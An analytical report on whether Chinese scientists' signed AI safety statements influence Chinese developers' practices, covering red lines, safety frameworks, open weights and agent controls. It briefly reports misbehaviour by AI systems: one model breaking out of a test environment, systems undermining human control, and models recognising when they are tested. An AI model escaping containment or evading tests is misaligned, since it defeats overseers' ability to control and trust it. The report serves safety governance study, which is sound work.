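# Whether Chinese scientists' international AI safety statements change what Chinese AI developers do

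## Who signs, who builds, and what would count as influence

International AI safety statements are joint texts in which scientists from several countries describe the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and recommend precautions. Senior Chinese scientists have signed these statements since October 2023, when they and foreign colleagues held the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The IDAIS meetings are closed, and each ends with a signed statement. Chinese scientists also contributed to the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of research priorities, and to the International AI Safety Report, a yearly scientific assessment that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.

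Only developers can take many of the precautions in these statements. In China, the people who sign the statements mostly have different employers from the people who build AI systems, and no statement binds a company. Chinese developers became more cautious in some respects during 2026, but it is harder to establish whether the scientists contributed to this, because regulators, foreign competitors and investors were also putting pressure on the same companies.

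### The scientists who sign

The best-known signatories work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu; and Xue Lan, a public policy scholar who has chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance. Peking University has close links to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed non-profit laboratory. Zeng Yi works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy, and leads the smaller Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

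Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, is an exception to the division between signing and building because it trains its own models and has published a risk framework for them. The other institutions can publish, advise and sit on committees, but they do not decide when Alibaba releases a model.

### The companies that build

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose models among the most capable available. China has perhaps a dozen candidates, compared with 1,245 generative AI services registered with the authorities by the end of October 2026, according to ABC Color's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA* (2026).

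Chinese AI developers differ in who owns and funds them. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are large listed groups that earn most of their money from other businesses. DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan; about 100 billion more followed in October, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) names Tencent as a backer of the October round, which gives one frontier developer a stake in another.

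The companies have shared a habit of publishing their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) explained that anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and use it as they like, including for cyberattacks. The developer cannot recall it. Not everyone can run the largest models, however. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs a server with around eight specialised Nvidia processors, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?*. Chinese companies often call such models "open source", although they usually keep the training data and methods private.

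By late 2026 the habit of releasing weights had become less uniform. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua, launched its flagship in November for paying subscribers only. It promised to release the weights after hardening the model against misuse but gave no date, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reported that MiniMax hoped to publish its weights within weeks, after internal and outside safety reviews.

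Accounts conflict on whether Alibaba broke with its past practice when it released Qwen4-Max without open weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) describes the closed release as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* reports that Alibaba had always sold its Max models as a service, announced in August 2026 that it would open one for the first time, and returned to its old practice three months later. Researchers need to establish how much Alibaba changed course before they can explain why.

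| Developer | Ownership | Leading model, early December 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng, with outside investors since June 2026 | V4.1-Flash | Open, per CafeF |
| Alibaba | Listed e-commerce and cloud group | Qwen4-Max | Closed, per Stan |
| Z.ai | Listed in Hong Kong | GLM-5.4 | Promised, no date, per Xataka |
| Moonshot AI | Start-up with Alibaba among its investors | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open since 4 November, per CafeF |
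| Tencent | Listed owner of WeChat | Hy4 | Promised in November, no date, per CafeF |
| ByteDance | Private company, developer of TikTok | Doubao series | Main models traditionally closed, some smaller ones open |
| Baidu | Listed search company | ERNIE 5.5 series | Base version of ERNIE 5.5 Flash open, per CafeF |
| MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | M4 | Planned after safety reviews, per Mediasat |

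Xiaomi, which makes phones, and the delivery company Meituan also train large models. None of these developers leads the world. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and the best American model scored 65 on an index of general capability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap matters for safety because many precautions apply only to the most capable models, and a company well behind the frontier can argue, sometimes fairly, that its own models are not yet capable enough to require them.

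### Frameworks, evaluations and loss of control

A safety framework is a developer's written policy that names severe risks, sets thresholds for them and commits the developer to some action when a model reaches a threshold. METR (2025), an American non-profit that tests AI models, has published a sample framework for a hypothetical company. It specifies when during development the company must run tests, sorts the results into risk tiers with safety margins, and sets out how managers decide whether to proceed.

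DeepSeek published its own framework in December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company compares each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. If the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in an area, DeepSeek may release it. If it matches or beats that model, staff must do further analysis, reduce the risks and obtain approval. If it is at the global frontier, DeepSeek may not publish the weights without documented evidence that the model stays safely below the company's red lines. The lower thresholds depend on the strongest open-weight model, so they rise whenever a competitor releases a stronger one.

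Such a policy depends on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with serious harm or act outside human control. Tencent, for example, tested Hy4 on designing biological experiments. CafeF reported that the model scored 30.4 out of 100, clearly below the leading models, and that Tencent concluded it did not make biological harm much easier. A low score can also mean that the testers did not try hard to draw out what the model can do, so METR requires the best available methods for doing this.

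Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. No test result so far meets that definition. Evaluators look for its components, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed one when it broke out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute. Ding and Anderson recounted the episode in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

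### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both safety and security, and in official usage it also covers control of political content. A Chinese company that promises 安全 testing may therefore mean tests for bioweapons knowledge, tests for forbidden opinions about Taiwan, or both.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, warned in 2025 that foreigners were overlooking this and so seeing more agreement than exists. His main example was a pledge on AI 安全 that 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, had said the pledge showed a "surprising consensus" with Western developers on safeguards. Colville compared it with standards that China's internet regulator issued three months later. The standards require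 developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. They also list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Ten of the 17 companies contributed to the standards.

Colville also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none, while Alibaba's named some and praised government work in the region. The test was small and is not evidence of how the companies handle weapons knowledge, but it does show that content control reaches the finished product.

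Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, conceded that control of political content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules. But they also pointed to a non-binding framework issued in September 2025 by TC260, the committee that drafts most of China's AI safety standards. The framework has new passages on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, on open-weight models and on loss of human control. A company's promise of 安全 ("safety" or "security") could therefore refer to political content or to these other risks, so it is weak evidence of influence unless the company names the risk it means.

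### What an outsider can observe

Outsiders can see a company's practice in its written policies, published test results, release decisions, and the measured behaviour of its models, but they cannot see its internal arguments.

A written policy has a date and exact wording, so its origins are the easiest to trace. It also takes the least work to produce, and a company can ignore it. Test results take more work and are scarcer. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6 per cent (about 31) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released in recent years. Some companies may have tested their models without publishing the results.

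Measuring how a model behaves does not require the company to be candid. In July 2025 CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, published evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine of them medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT anonymises most of its results, however, so it is hard to follow one company over time. Release decisions cover whether and when a model comes out, which abilities it has, and whether its weights are released. A company can lose users and revenue by holding back a model, so such a decision is better evidence of conduct than a policy is, but it is also the kind of evidence with the most other possible explanations.

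### What would show that the signatories caused a change

A convincing case for influence needs four things. The company should have begun the change only after the scientists' statement appeared. Its wording should match the statement's in some detail it would be unlikely to arrive at independently. A named person or document should connect the statement to the change. And no other cause should be enough to explain the change.

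Suppose that in March a group of scientists signs a statement asking developers to test whether a model can copy itself to another server, and to withhold any model that succeeds in more than one attempt in twenty. In September an imaginary company, Lantern, publishes a policy with the same test and cut-off, and thanks one of the signatories for advice. This looks like strong evidence that the statement influenced Lantern, mainly because the cut-offs match. Many people worry about self-copying models, but few would choose one in twenty as the limit.

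If a compulsory national standard issued in June had set the same test and cut-off, Lantern would have had to comply whatever the scientists had signed, so its compliance would not be evidence of direct influence. If the thanked signatory had drafted that standard, the influence would be indirect, through the state. And if an American laboratory had used the one-in-twenty cut-off the year before, the scientists and Lantern may both have copied it.

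Real cases are harder to judge. DeepSeek attributes its red lines mainly to expert judgement on frontier safety and to the emerging international discussion, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. This could equally refer to the scientists' statements or to American companies' policies. Timing doesn't settle the question either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave DeepSeek a failing grade in July, five months before the framework appeared, so someone could credit the institute on the same grounds. The test can also miss real influence, because a private conversation that changed an executive's mind would leave no matching text.

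### The rival causes

Binding regulation is the most obvious alternative explanation. A company must file a model with the internet regulator before launching it to the public in China, and in early November 2026 an official at the country's top economic planning body said the body was speeding up new safety standards, Ding and Anderson reported. If regulation were the cause, companies should change at about the same time and describe the changes in the standard's language. But regulation is hard to separate from scientists' influence, because universities and research laboratories helped write the TC260 framework, and some of what looks like the state's influence may have begun with scientists.

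Export rules would have narrower effects. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson linked the proposal to reduced offensive cyber abilities in new models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot. A rule of this kind could explain weaker hacking skills and closed weights, but it would not explain why a company starts testing whether its model resists being switched off.

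Chinese developers may also be imitating American ones. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release because of its cyber abilities. People also carry ideas between companies, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work at OpenAI. Imitation should show up as categories and thresholds borrowed from American companies' policies, so any Chinese text that resembles a scientists' statement also needs to be compared with those policies.

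The influence of liability and investors is harder to establish. The security firm CrowdStrike said in the autumn that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, the sort of news that worries a company with new shareholders and foreign customers. But there is little direct evidence that fear of lawsuits has changed what any Chinese developer does. The commercial motive is clearer. Xataka interpreted Z.ai's delay in releasing its model weights as a way to make users pay, with safety as the official reason.

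A shortage of computing power can also look like caution. Tom's Hardware reported that Z.ai delayed its release schedule because it had less access to advanced chips, and OhmyNews reported that DeepSeek capped free use of its service from 16 November because it lacked chips and data centres. A delay for safety should leave evidence, such as test results or a model with some ability removed. When a model is merely late, a lack of chips is the simpler explanation.

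## What the International Dialogues on AI Safety asked of developers

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) produced five signed statements between October 2023 and April 2026. The signatories wrote mainly for governments. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, classes the 2023 statement and both 2024 statements as applying primarily to governments rather than the private sector. But all five statements also contain demands on companies, and those demands became much more specific over time.

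### Near Oxford, October 2023

The first meeting in the series was held at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023. The partners were the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley; FAR AI, a research non-profit; and the Ditchley Foundation. The Center's press release of 31 October, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), gives the venue. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, gives the same venue and the dates. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* puts the meeting at Bletchley Park, probably by confusion with the British government's AI Safety Summit, which opened there on 1 November.

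The 19 signatories wanted governments to make developers register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives. They also wanted frontier developers to have to accept independent audits of their security and models, and give the authorities their risk assessments. Before deployment, and during training for the most advanced models, they said a developer should show regulators that its system would not cross certain red lines, which they had not yet defined. The Chinese version is slightly stricter than the English one because it says developers must show this to get regulators' approval, which sounds like a licence.

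The scientists called on leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety. This was the only demand they made directly of developers rather than through regulators.

The signatories also wanted any system that crossed a red line to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. A company that has published its model's weights cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded. Taken literally, the demand rules out open release of any model that might later turn out to cross a red line, and the signatories did not discuss that conflict.

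### Beijing, March 2024: the five red lines

The second meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at a hotel beside Beijing's Summer Palace. The Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that runs the series, organised it with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) the signatories finally listed the lines:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system must not be capable of copying or upgrading itself unless people have expressly agreed to this and helped. Building a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
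- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its own power and influence "unduly".
- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines.

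The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit an ability, so a model that can copy itself in a laboratory has crossed the replication line even if it never does so in public use. The line on power seeking prohibits only conduct. None of the five lines sets a numerical threshold, and "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are not defined, so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether the same test result shows that a model has crossed a line. The signatories seem to have known this, since they called for methods of testing the lines before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing them.

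The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who should use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. Nobody can yet prove this mathematically for a large language model, so in practice developers would have to rely on tests. The scientists also repeated the demand that a third of research spending go to safety, this time addressing both developers and government funders.

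### Venice, September 2024: safety cases and early warnings

The Safe AI Forum held the third meeting with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, from 5 to 8 September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) brought the red lines closer to a procedure.

A developer would measure what its model can do. Below an "early-warning threshold", the capability level at which a model may be approaching a red line, limited testing would be enough. Above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case before deployment. The signatories defined a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe, as engineers already provide in other safety-critical fields. Outside auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records would check its claims before deployment. States could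 also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or deployed it. After release, the developer would keep monitoring the model, possibly with automatic checks that shut it down when someone runs it outside its intended conditions.

According to FAR.AI's summary, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), national safety authorities were to impose these requirements. The other two Venice proposals were also for governments. One was a set of emergency agreements covering model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", which are warning signs agreed in advance. The other was a group of funds for research into verifying developers' safety claims. The signatories wanted these funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI research spending but did not repeat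 the figure of one third.

The Venice statement's influence is hard to trace. Its signatories wrote that their thresholds built on existing voluntary commitments such as responsible scaling policies, a kind of safety framework that American developers had already adopted. If a Chinese company now publishes a policy with warning thresholds below its red lines, it could have taken the idea from Venice or directly from the Americans. A requirement that the company's safety case convince outside scientists would be better evidence of Venice's influence, although that idea also came from elsewhere.

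### Shanghai, July 2025: misalignment in existing models

The fourth meeting ran from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. The Safe AI Forum's partners were Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao heads. The meeting was about misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and especially about deception.

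The Shanghai signatories stated that some existing AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) pointed out that earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future. Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, and its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, but its comparison with the Beijing text is accurate. A company could reasonably have answered the Beijing statement by saying that its models were nowhere near the red lines. After the Shanghai statement, it would need to have checked its models before saying so.

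The organisers list three demands on the FAR.AI page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Developers should provide safety assurance through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after deployment. The international community should set red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design, so that nobody has to add safety afterwards. The demands on companies mostly repeated those made in Venice, and Concordia AI also found that much of the content echoed previous statements.

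### London, April 2026: cyberattacks and biological misuse

The Safe AI Forum and Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the scientists' fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The statement reached the public weeks later, when Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduced it in Chinese and English on 27 May. The university reported it in English on 3 June.

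This time the signatories were most concerned about people misusing AI. They warned that within a year, on current trends, criminals and other non-state actors with very little capacity of their own would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

On cyberattacks, the scientists asked developers to do the following:

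- agree with governments on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing before deployment and, where warranted, a delayed release
- give verified defenders early access, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers get the model
- control access to the most capable models, for example by checking users' identity, and monitor for misuse

Participants in the dialogues wanted the thresholds in a "legal compact" because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough on their own. They considered delay particularly important for open-weight models.

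On biology, the signatories asked developers of closed models to strengthen refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, and to add identity checks and targeted monitoring. Most of these measures are useless once anyone can download the model, and the signatories described existing safeguards, especially on open-weight models, as "fragile and routinely bypassed". They therefore mainly asked open-weight developers to filter the training data so that the model never learns the most dangerous biology. They admitted that filtering is not a lasting solution on its own and might only slow the spread of the knowledge.

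In 2023 the scientists asked for red lines without naming any. By 2026 they were telling developers which safeguard suits which kind of release, and several of the items were specific enough for an engineer to start work on. But the 2026 London text is also narrower. It lists no red lines, sets no share of research spending for safety, and mentions loss of control only as one of the future risks. A company could follow all of it without ever testing whether its model deceives its developers.

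### Who signed

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories from the first four meetings. The London column is incomplete because it includes only the two Chinese signatories named in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The table covers only people at institutions in China.

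| Institution | Near Oxford, 2023 | Beijing, 2024 | Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 | London, 2026 (incomplete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University, including staff also at Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, He Tianxing; Zhang Ya-Qin uncertain | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Xu Wei, He Tianxing | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |
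| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Zhang Hongjiang | Zhang Hongjiang, Wang Zhongyuan, Huang Tiejun (also Peking University) | Zhang Hongjiang, Wang Zhongyuan | – | |
| Peking University | – | Yang Yaodong | Yang Yaodong | – | |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi | Zeng Yi | Zeng Yi | – | |
| Shanghai AI Lab | – | – | Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao | Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie | |
| Fudan University | – | – | – | Gao Qiqi, Pan Xudong | |
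| CAICT | – | – | – | Wei Kai, Hu Naying | |
| Companies that train frontier models | – | Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Li Hang (ByteDance) | Tang Jie (Zhipu, also Tsinghua) | Zhu Yibo (StepFun) | |
| Other companies and organisations | – | Tian Tian (RealAI), Tian Suning (China Broadband Capital) | – | Tian Tian (RealAI), Brian Tse (Concordia AI) | |
| No institution given | – | Fu Ying | Fu Ying | Fu Ying | |

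Zhang Ya-Qin attended the Venice dialogue, but whether he signed the statement is uncertain. The FAR.AI page marks him as a signatory, but the IDAIS list does not include him.

Employees of Chinese developers have signed the dialogues' statements. Zhang Peng, the founder and chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai), and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed in Beijing. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, a start-up that trains large models, signed in Shanghai, as Concordia AI confirms in its account.

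Company signatures continued after Beijing, but there were fewer and they came from different people. No one from ByteDance signed after Beijing, and no one from Zhipu signed in Shanghai. The lists do not show who was invited or who declined, so Zhipu's absence does not establish that it lost interest. Nobody on the first four lists worked for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot or MiniMax. American developers were hardly better represented. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, but no signatory gave OpenAI, Google or Meta as an employer.

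The two CAICT signatories in Shanghai may matter more to companies than another professor would, because both also hold posts in the AIIA, the industry alliance through which Chinese companies sign safety pledges.

### What a signature commits anyone to

People sign these statements as individuals. The lists give their job titles, but no company or university is a party. For example, Shanghai AI Lab co-hosted the Shanghai meeting, and its director, Zhou Bowen, attended. Two of the lab's researchers signed the statement, but his name is not on the list.

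The signatories make recommendations, mostly to other people. In Beijing they made one promise of their own, to extend the list of red lines at later meetings. They do not have to report on anything, nobody follows up with them or their employers, and a signatory who ignores the text faces no penalty. As Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng was in a position to push for a third of its research budget to go to safety, but his signature did not oblige him to do so, or even to publish the actual share. Li Hang, as a head of research, probably could not have committed that share alone.

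The organisers describe the purpose of the first meeting as building a shared understanding of the risks, informing talks between governments and preparing the ground for cooperation. They have never claimed that the statements bind anyone. On this view, the statements are meant to be presented to people with power. In Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. In Shanghai, they presented their statement to officials and senior executives of Chinese technology companies.

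These meetings are evidence that the wording reached company leaders, a necessary step towards influencing them, but they are not evidence of much more. The organisers say the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but do not name those officials or report what any executive agreed to do. Lee is not on the list of signatories.

Agreed wording also saves the scientists from renegotiating everything each time, and in Venice they referred back to the Beijing red lines. A Chinese company or regulator can borrow a red line that Yao and Xue Lan have signed without appearing to copy an American company's policy. Researchers tracing such borrowing should work from the Chinese versions, which do not always match the English. For example, the stakes in the London text are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives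 in the official Chinese translation.

### Two checks on a company

Outsiders can't check whether a company meets the demand to spend a third of its research budget on safety, because the company need not publish the figure and could relabel ordinary work as safety research if someone asked. Two of the London demands are more useful.

The first is data filtering, which outsiders can test on any open-weight model without the developer's permission. They would check the model's technical report for a description of what the company removed from the training data and how it measured the effect. Then they would download the model and give it two sets of questions, one on ordinary biology and one on dangerous virology. If the model does badly on both, it is weak at biology. If it does well on the first and badly on the second, the company may have filtered the data, or it may only have trained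 the model to refuse. To tell these apart, the testers would retrain their copy until it stops refusing and ask again. If the knowledge comes back quickly, it was probably in the model before the retraining. Running the same test on the company's previous model would show whether anything changed after April 2026.

The second check covers testing and delay, and it also works for closed models. For each major release, an outsider would look for a published cyber capability threshold, test results and the tester's name, and compare the dates of the threshold and results with the release date. A threshold published on the same day as the model is weak evidence, because the company could have chosen it to fit the results. The best evidence would be a model that reached an existing threshold and was then released late or only to verified users.

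As written, DeepSeek's December 2026 framework would pass part of this check, since it covers cyberattacks and sets conditions for releasing weights. But DeepSeek set those conditions alone, whereas the London signatories wanted companies and governments to set the thresholds together and put them into a legal agreement.

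## Chinese participation in the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda and the International AI Safety Report is an evidence review. Both call for less from companies than the IDAIS statements do. A company could accept everything in them without delaying a model or spending a third of its research budget on safety. Several of the Chinese scientists who signed the IDAIS statements also worked on these two documents. The 2025 Singapore Consensus had no contributors from Chinese AI companies, but staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei contributed to the 2026 edition.

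### How the Singapore Consensus was written

On 26 April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met at the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a planning committee of eight drafted the document based on the International AI Safety Report and existing lists of research priorities, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The committee sent the draft to all the participants, who commented on it in writing and in person over several rounds.

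MLex's *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus* (2025) reports that Singapore had published the result by 8 May. That left at most twelve days for changes after the meeting, so much of the text probably came from the committee's draft. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University sat on the committee, so they probably had more influence than most contributors.

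The Singapore Consensus covers technical research, not policy. It gives special attention to work that competitors could share without losing much of an advantage, and compares such sharing to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety.

Experts can agree on what to study more easily than on how dangerous AI is. The International AI Safety Report says that some experts consider loss of control implausible within the next several years, while others consider it likely. A Chinese scientist's name on the list of contributors is therefore no evidence that he or she expects loss of control to happen.

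### One problem from each research area

The contributors divided the research into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment.

One problem in assessing risk is how to let outsiders test a model securely. The tester needs enough access to find dangerous abilities, but the developer does not want its weights stolen. The tester should also keep the exact tests secret so that the developer cannot prepare the model to pass them. Song and colleagues want researchers to build a testing system that protects both sides. Published weights cannot be stolen, so among Chinese models the problem mainly concerns closed ones such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

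Researchers don't yet know how to build systems whose safeguards survive tampering. The best defences for open-weight models often fail after a few dozen steps of extra training on harmful examples. Researchers might do better by changing the data in the first stage of training, or by teaching the model harmless but false information about dangerous subjects. This problem is especially relevant to Chinese developers because so many of them publish their models' weights.

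Controlling a deployed system includes finding the people who misuse it. A company that runs a chatbot can look for accounts asking how to build a weapon, but it may also flag researchers testing the safeguards, and a careful attacker can spread the questions over several accounts. Detection methods therefore need to raise few false alarms, and even a perfect method would not cover downloaded copies of a model.

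### The Chinese contributors in 2025

Fifteen contributors listed a Chinese institution as their affiliation. Eight were from Tsinghua, including Xue, Zhang, Xu Wei and Huang Minlie. Zeng Yi and Fan Jinyu came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Lu Chaochao and Wang Jingren from Shanghai AI Lab, Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng from Concordia AI, and Dai Juntao from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Six of the fifteen have signed at least one IDAIS statement. Zhang Hongjiang, who signed IDAIS statements for the Beijing Academy, also contributed but listed other affiliations.

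*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 of the 15 as authors. Wang Jingren is not on the author list, and neither are the contributors from Anthropic and Meta.

Nobody on either list worked for a Chinese AI company. The closest affiliation was with Shanghai AI Lab, which trains its own models. American companies had 11 contributors: four from Google DeepMind, two each from OpenAI and Microsoft, and one each from Anthropic, Meta and xAI. OpenAI sent its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, according to the participant list from SCAI (2025).

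The Chinese companies may have declined to come, or the organisers may not have invited them. No DeepSeek or Alibaba employee helped write the agenda, so it could reach those companies only through people who read it or knew the scientists. Staff from the American companies did take part, and could object to anything they thought impractical. The agenda mentions DeepSeek's work only as an example of distillation, which transfers knowledge from a large model to a smaller one.

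### Chinese companies in the 2026 edition

Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has a noticeably different contributor list from the first consensus. Five of the 14 steering committee members came from Chinese institutions: Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin, Andrew Yao, Brian Tse and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI was one of the three lead writers.

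The table counts everyone with a Chinese affiliation, including committee members, writers and the secretariat.

| Affiliation | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 8 | 3 |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (Andrew Yao) | 0 | 1 |
| Shanghai AI Lab | 2 | 5 |
| Concordia AI | 2 | 4 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2 | 0 |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 1 | 0 |
| CAICT | 0 | 2 |
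| Fudan and Zhejiang universities | 0 | 2 |
| RealAI | 0 | 1 |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei | 0 | 4 (one each) |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 22 |

The four company contributors were Liu Dapeng of Alibaba, Sunny Yuqing Sun of ByteDance, Yang Xiaofang of the payments company Ant Group, and Xiao Yajun of Huawei. The list doesn't give job titles, so it is unclear whether the four could influence a release decision. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent, four of the best-known developers of open-weight models, still had no contributors. American developers had six, down from 11.

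The new text also covered open-weight models in more detail, and the contributors estimated that these were 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. They wanted developers to test, before release, what a model could do after someone deliberately retrained it for harm. They also recommended filtering dangerous material out of the training data, because they considered this the hardest safeguard to remove from a published model.

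The IDAIS statement signed in London had asked open-weight developers for the same kind of filtering a month earlier, and Yao and Zhang were involved in both texts. If Alibaba announced that it filters dangerous biology out of its training data, the timing would be consistent with influence from either document. Liu Dapeng's participation would at least link a named employee to the Singapore text.

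Concern about models resisting control had also grown. The 2025 International AI Safety Report said that existing systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. The 2026 edition described behaviour that undermines human control as "a major challenge to safety testing in practice", partly because some models can tell when they are being tested.

### Chinese companies' methods for controlling agents

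Bengio and colleagues published the 2026 text with a companion report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human help. The companion report contains ten principles, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its task and making sure people can always stop it. It illustrates these principles with existing practices, many from Chinese companies.

ByteDance developed AgentArmor, a method that turns the record of an agent's actions into a graph so that engineers can check it for security problems as they would a computer program. Z.ai runs its AutoGLM agent in the cloud, where people can replay each action or intervene. Tencent Cloud gives each session its own virtual machine and clears the memory afterwards. DeepSeek built a platform that runs agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit the damage an agent can do.

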